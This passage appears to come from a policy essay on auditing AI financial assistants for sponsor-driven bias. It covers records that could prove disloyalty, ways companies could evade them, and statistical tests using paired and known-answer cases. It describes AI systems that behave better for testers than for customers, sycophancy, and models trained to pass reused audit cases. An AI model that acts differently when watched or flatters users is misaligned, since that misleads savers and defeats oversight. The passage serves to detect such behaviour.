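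Fiduciaries already have to keep records. Benthall and Shekman list record-keeping and giving an account to beneficiaries among the duties of trustees, and keeping books among those of investment advisers. For AI assistants, they include a proposed duty to make the "objective function" transparent, which is the quantity the system's designers set it to maximise. Five kinds of record would help prove disloyalty, though a company could try to get around each of them.

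| Record | What it can prove | How a company could evade it |
|---|---|---|
| System prompts, the operator's written instructions to the model | The company told the model to favour a sponsor | Build the preference into training, or into the search results the model reads |
| Training objectives | The company rewarded the model for sales or time spent | Reward something that sounds neutral but has the same effect |
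| Revenue contracts | Who paid, when, and for what | Hide the payment in another deal, or promote its own products |
| Logs of conversations | What customers were told, and how often | Delete them early, or keep only a favourable selection |
| Version records | Which system gave an answer, and what had changed | Leave small updates unrecorded |

System prompts are the easiest of these to read, but they may not show everything that influenced the advice. Pouryousef and colleagues found ads in the results that outside tools return to a model, and the operator's prompt may not mention them. Logs should therefore include the model's inputs as well as its outputs. In tests by Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, ChatGPT's API returned about 37 web pages per question but cited only about three in its answer. An investigator who saw only the citations would miss most of the material that could have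 influenced the recommendation.

Training objectives are useful evidence of what the company intended. They are less useful for predicting a particular answer, because a model may not learn exactly what its developer rewarded. For example, a company that rewarded customer satisfaction could still have produced a model that favours well-known brands.

Version records matter because a product's name can stay the same while the model behind it changes. Maier and colleagues found that GPT-4o recommended the sponsored flight 45% of the time, while the original study's figures implied about 71%. They suspect that OpenAI had updated the model between the two studies. If a company can no longer run the version that advised a saver in March, a test in November may be weak evidence of the advice she received.

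The records are most persuasive in combination. Suppose a contract with a fund manager begins on 1 March, the company changes its model on 3 March, and the logs show recommendations of the manager's fund rising from 22% to 30% that week. The fund might have cut its charges, so investigators would also check whether recommendations of similar funds rose. If they did not, and the company's files give no other reason for the update, investigators would have good reason to suspect that the contract influenced the recommendations. The law could also presume that a missing required record would have counted against the company, so that the company would gain nothing by deleting it.

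### Systems that behave differently for testers

A system may give better advice during tests than it gives to customers. Its developer may have designed it that way, or its training may have had that effect without anyone intending it. Volkswagen similarly used software in its cars that recognised official emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on, then reduced them on the road.

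Investigators can reduce this risk by testing without notice and making their requests resemble ordinary ones. They can also compare their test answers with logged answers to real customers who asked similar questions. A large difference would justify a closer look, though it would not prove deception.

A stronger method is to run the comparison on ordinary conversations. A company could remove all sponsor influence from a randomly chosen 1% of them and compare the recommendations with those in the other 99%. Because these conversations are with real customers, there is no tester for the system to recognise. An inspector would still have to confirm that the company had removed the influence, and would need to be more independent of the company than the old Gujarat auditors were of the plants.

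### Biases that a comparison misses

A paired test can only detect the effect of something the investigators think to vary. If they do not know which of 50 fund managers paid, they could test all 50, but at the 5% level they should expect two or three false alarms even if nobody paid. Tightening the level to 0.1% for each fund would prevent most of these, but would require roughly 1,000 answers in each arm for every fund. A revenue contract that names the payer would save investigators nearly all of this work.

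Investigators could test for sycophancy as well as for the influence of payments. They could ask which fund has lower charges, with and without a remark that the saver already likes one of them, much as the mystery shoppers arrived with mistaken beliefs. Her opinion does not affect the funds' charges, so a change in the answer would be a sign of sycophancy.

But the test does not detect honest error. If the model recommends an unsuitable fund because its information is out of date, it will do so equally often with and without the sponsor. The test also does not detect a bias that every tested version shares. If a developer trained its model on material that a fund manager had paid for, and investigators then removed only the manager's name from the instructions, both versions would still favour his fund.

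### Cases with known answers

To find these faults, investigators need at least some questions to which they already know the right answer, as the researchers did with the Swiss patient's X-ray. They could ask the AI to choose between two funds that track the same index and differ only in their charges, since the cheaper fund is better. For harder questions, independent experts could judge the advice, and the investigators could keep only the cases on which the experts largely agree. Schoar argues that fiduciary standards should concern whether advice was sound when given, rather than later losses, and experts can apply that standard without waiting thirty years for a pension to pay out.

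Investigators can measure a system's competence directly by testing it on cases with known answers, and the same test can reveal bias without a copy of the system that has no sponsor. They would write 200 cases, with the sponsor's fund the right choice in half of them. Mistakes that mostly favour the sponsor would suggest bias, because a system that is merely unreliable should make mistakes in both directions.

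| | Wrongly chose the sponsor's fund (of 100) | Wrongly rejected it (of 100) | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable system | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Biased system | 35 | 5 | 40 |

Both systems are wrong in a fifth of the cases. But if mistakes were equally likely in either direction, a split as uneven as 35 to 5 would occur only about once in 700,000 tests. The pattern would not prove that anyone had paid, because a model may favour a famous fund manager just because he appears more often in its training data. Investigators would need the contracts or training records to tell these explanations apart.

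Experts on a panel may share a mistake that is common in their profession, as the Canadian advisers did, and some may have ties to the companies whose products they judge. If investigators reuse the same cases, developers can train their models to pass them, so the cases have to stay secret and change regularly.

The cases experts agree on also tend to be easier. Equally honest experts may give different answers to a saver deciding whether to give up a guaranteed pension, and a sponsor's influence could be hardest to see in such cases because several answers are defensible. A paired test still works on these questions because it checks only whether the answer depends on who paid.
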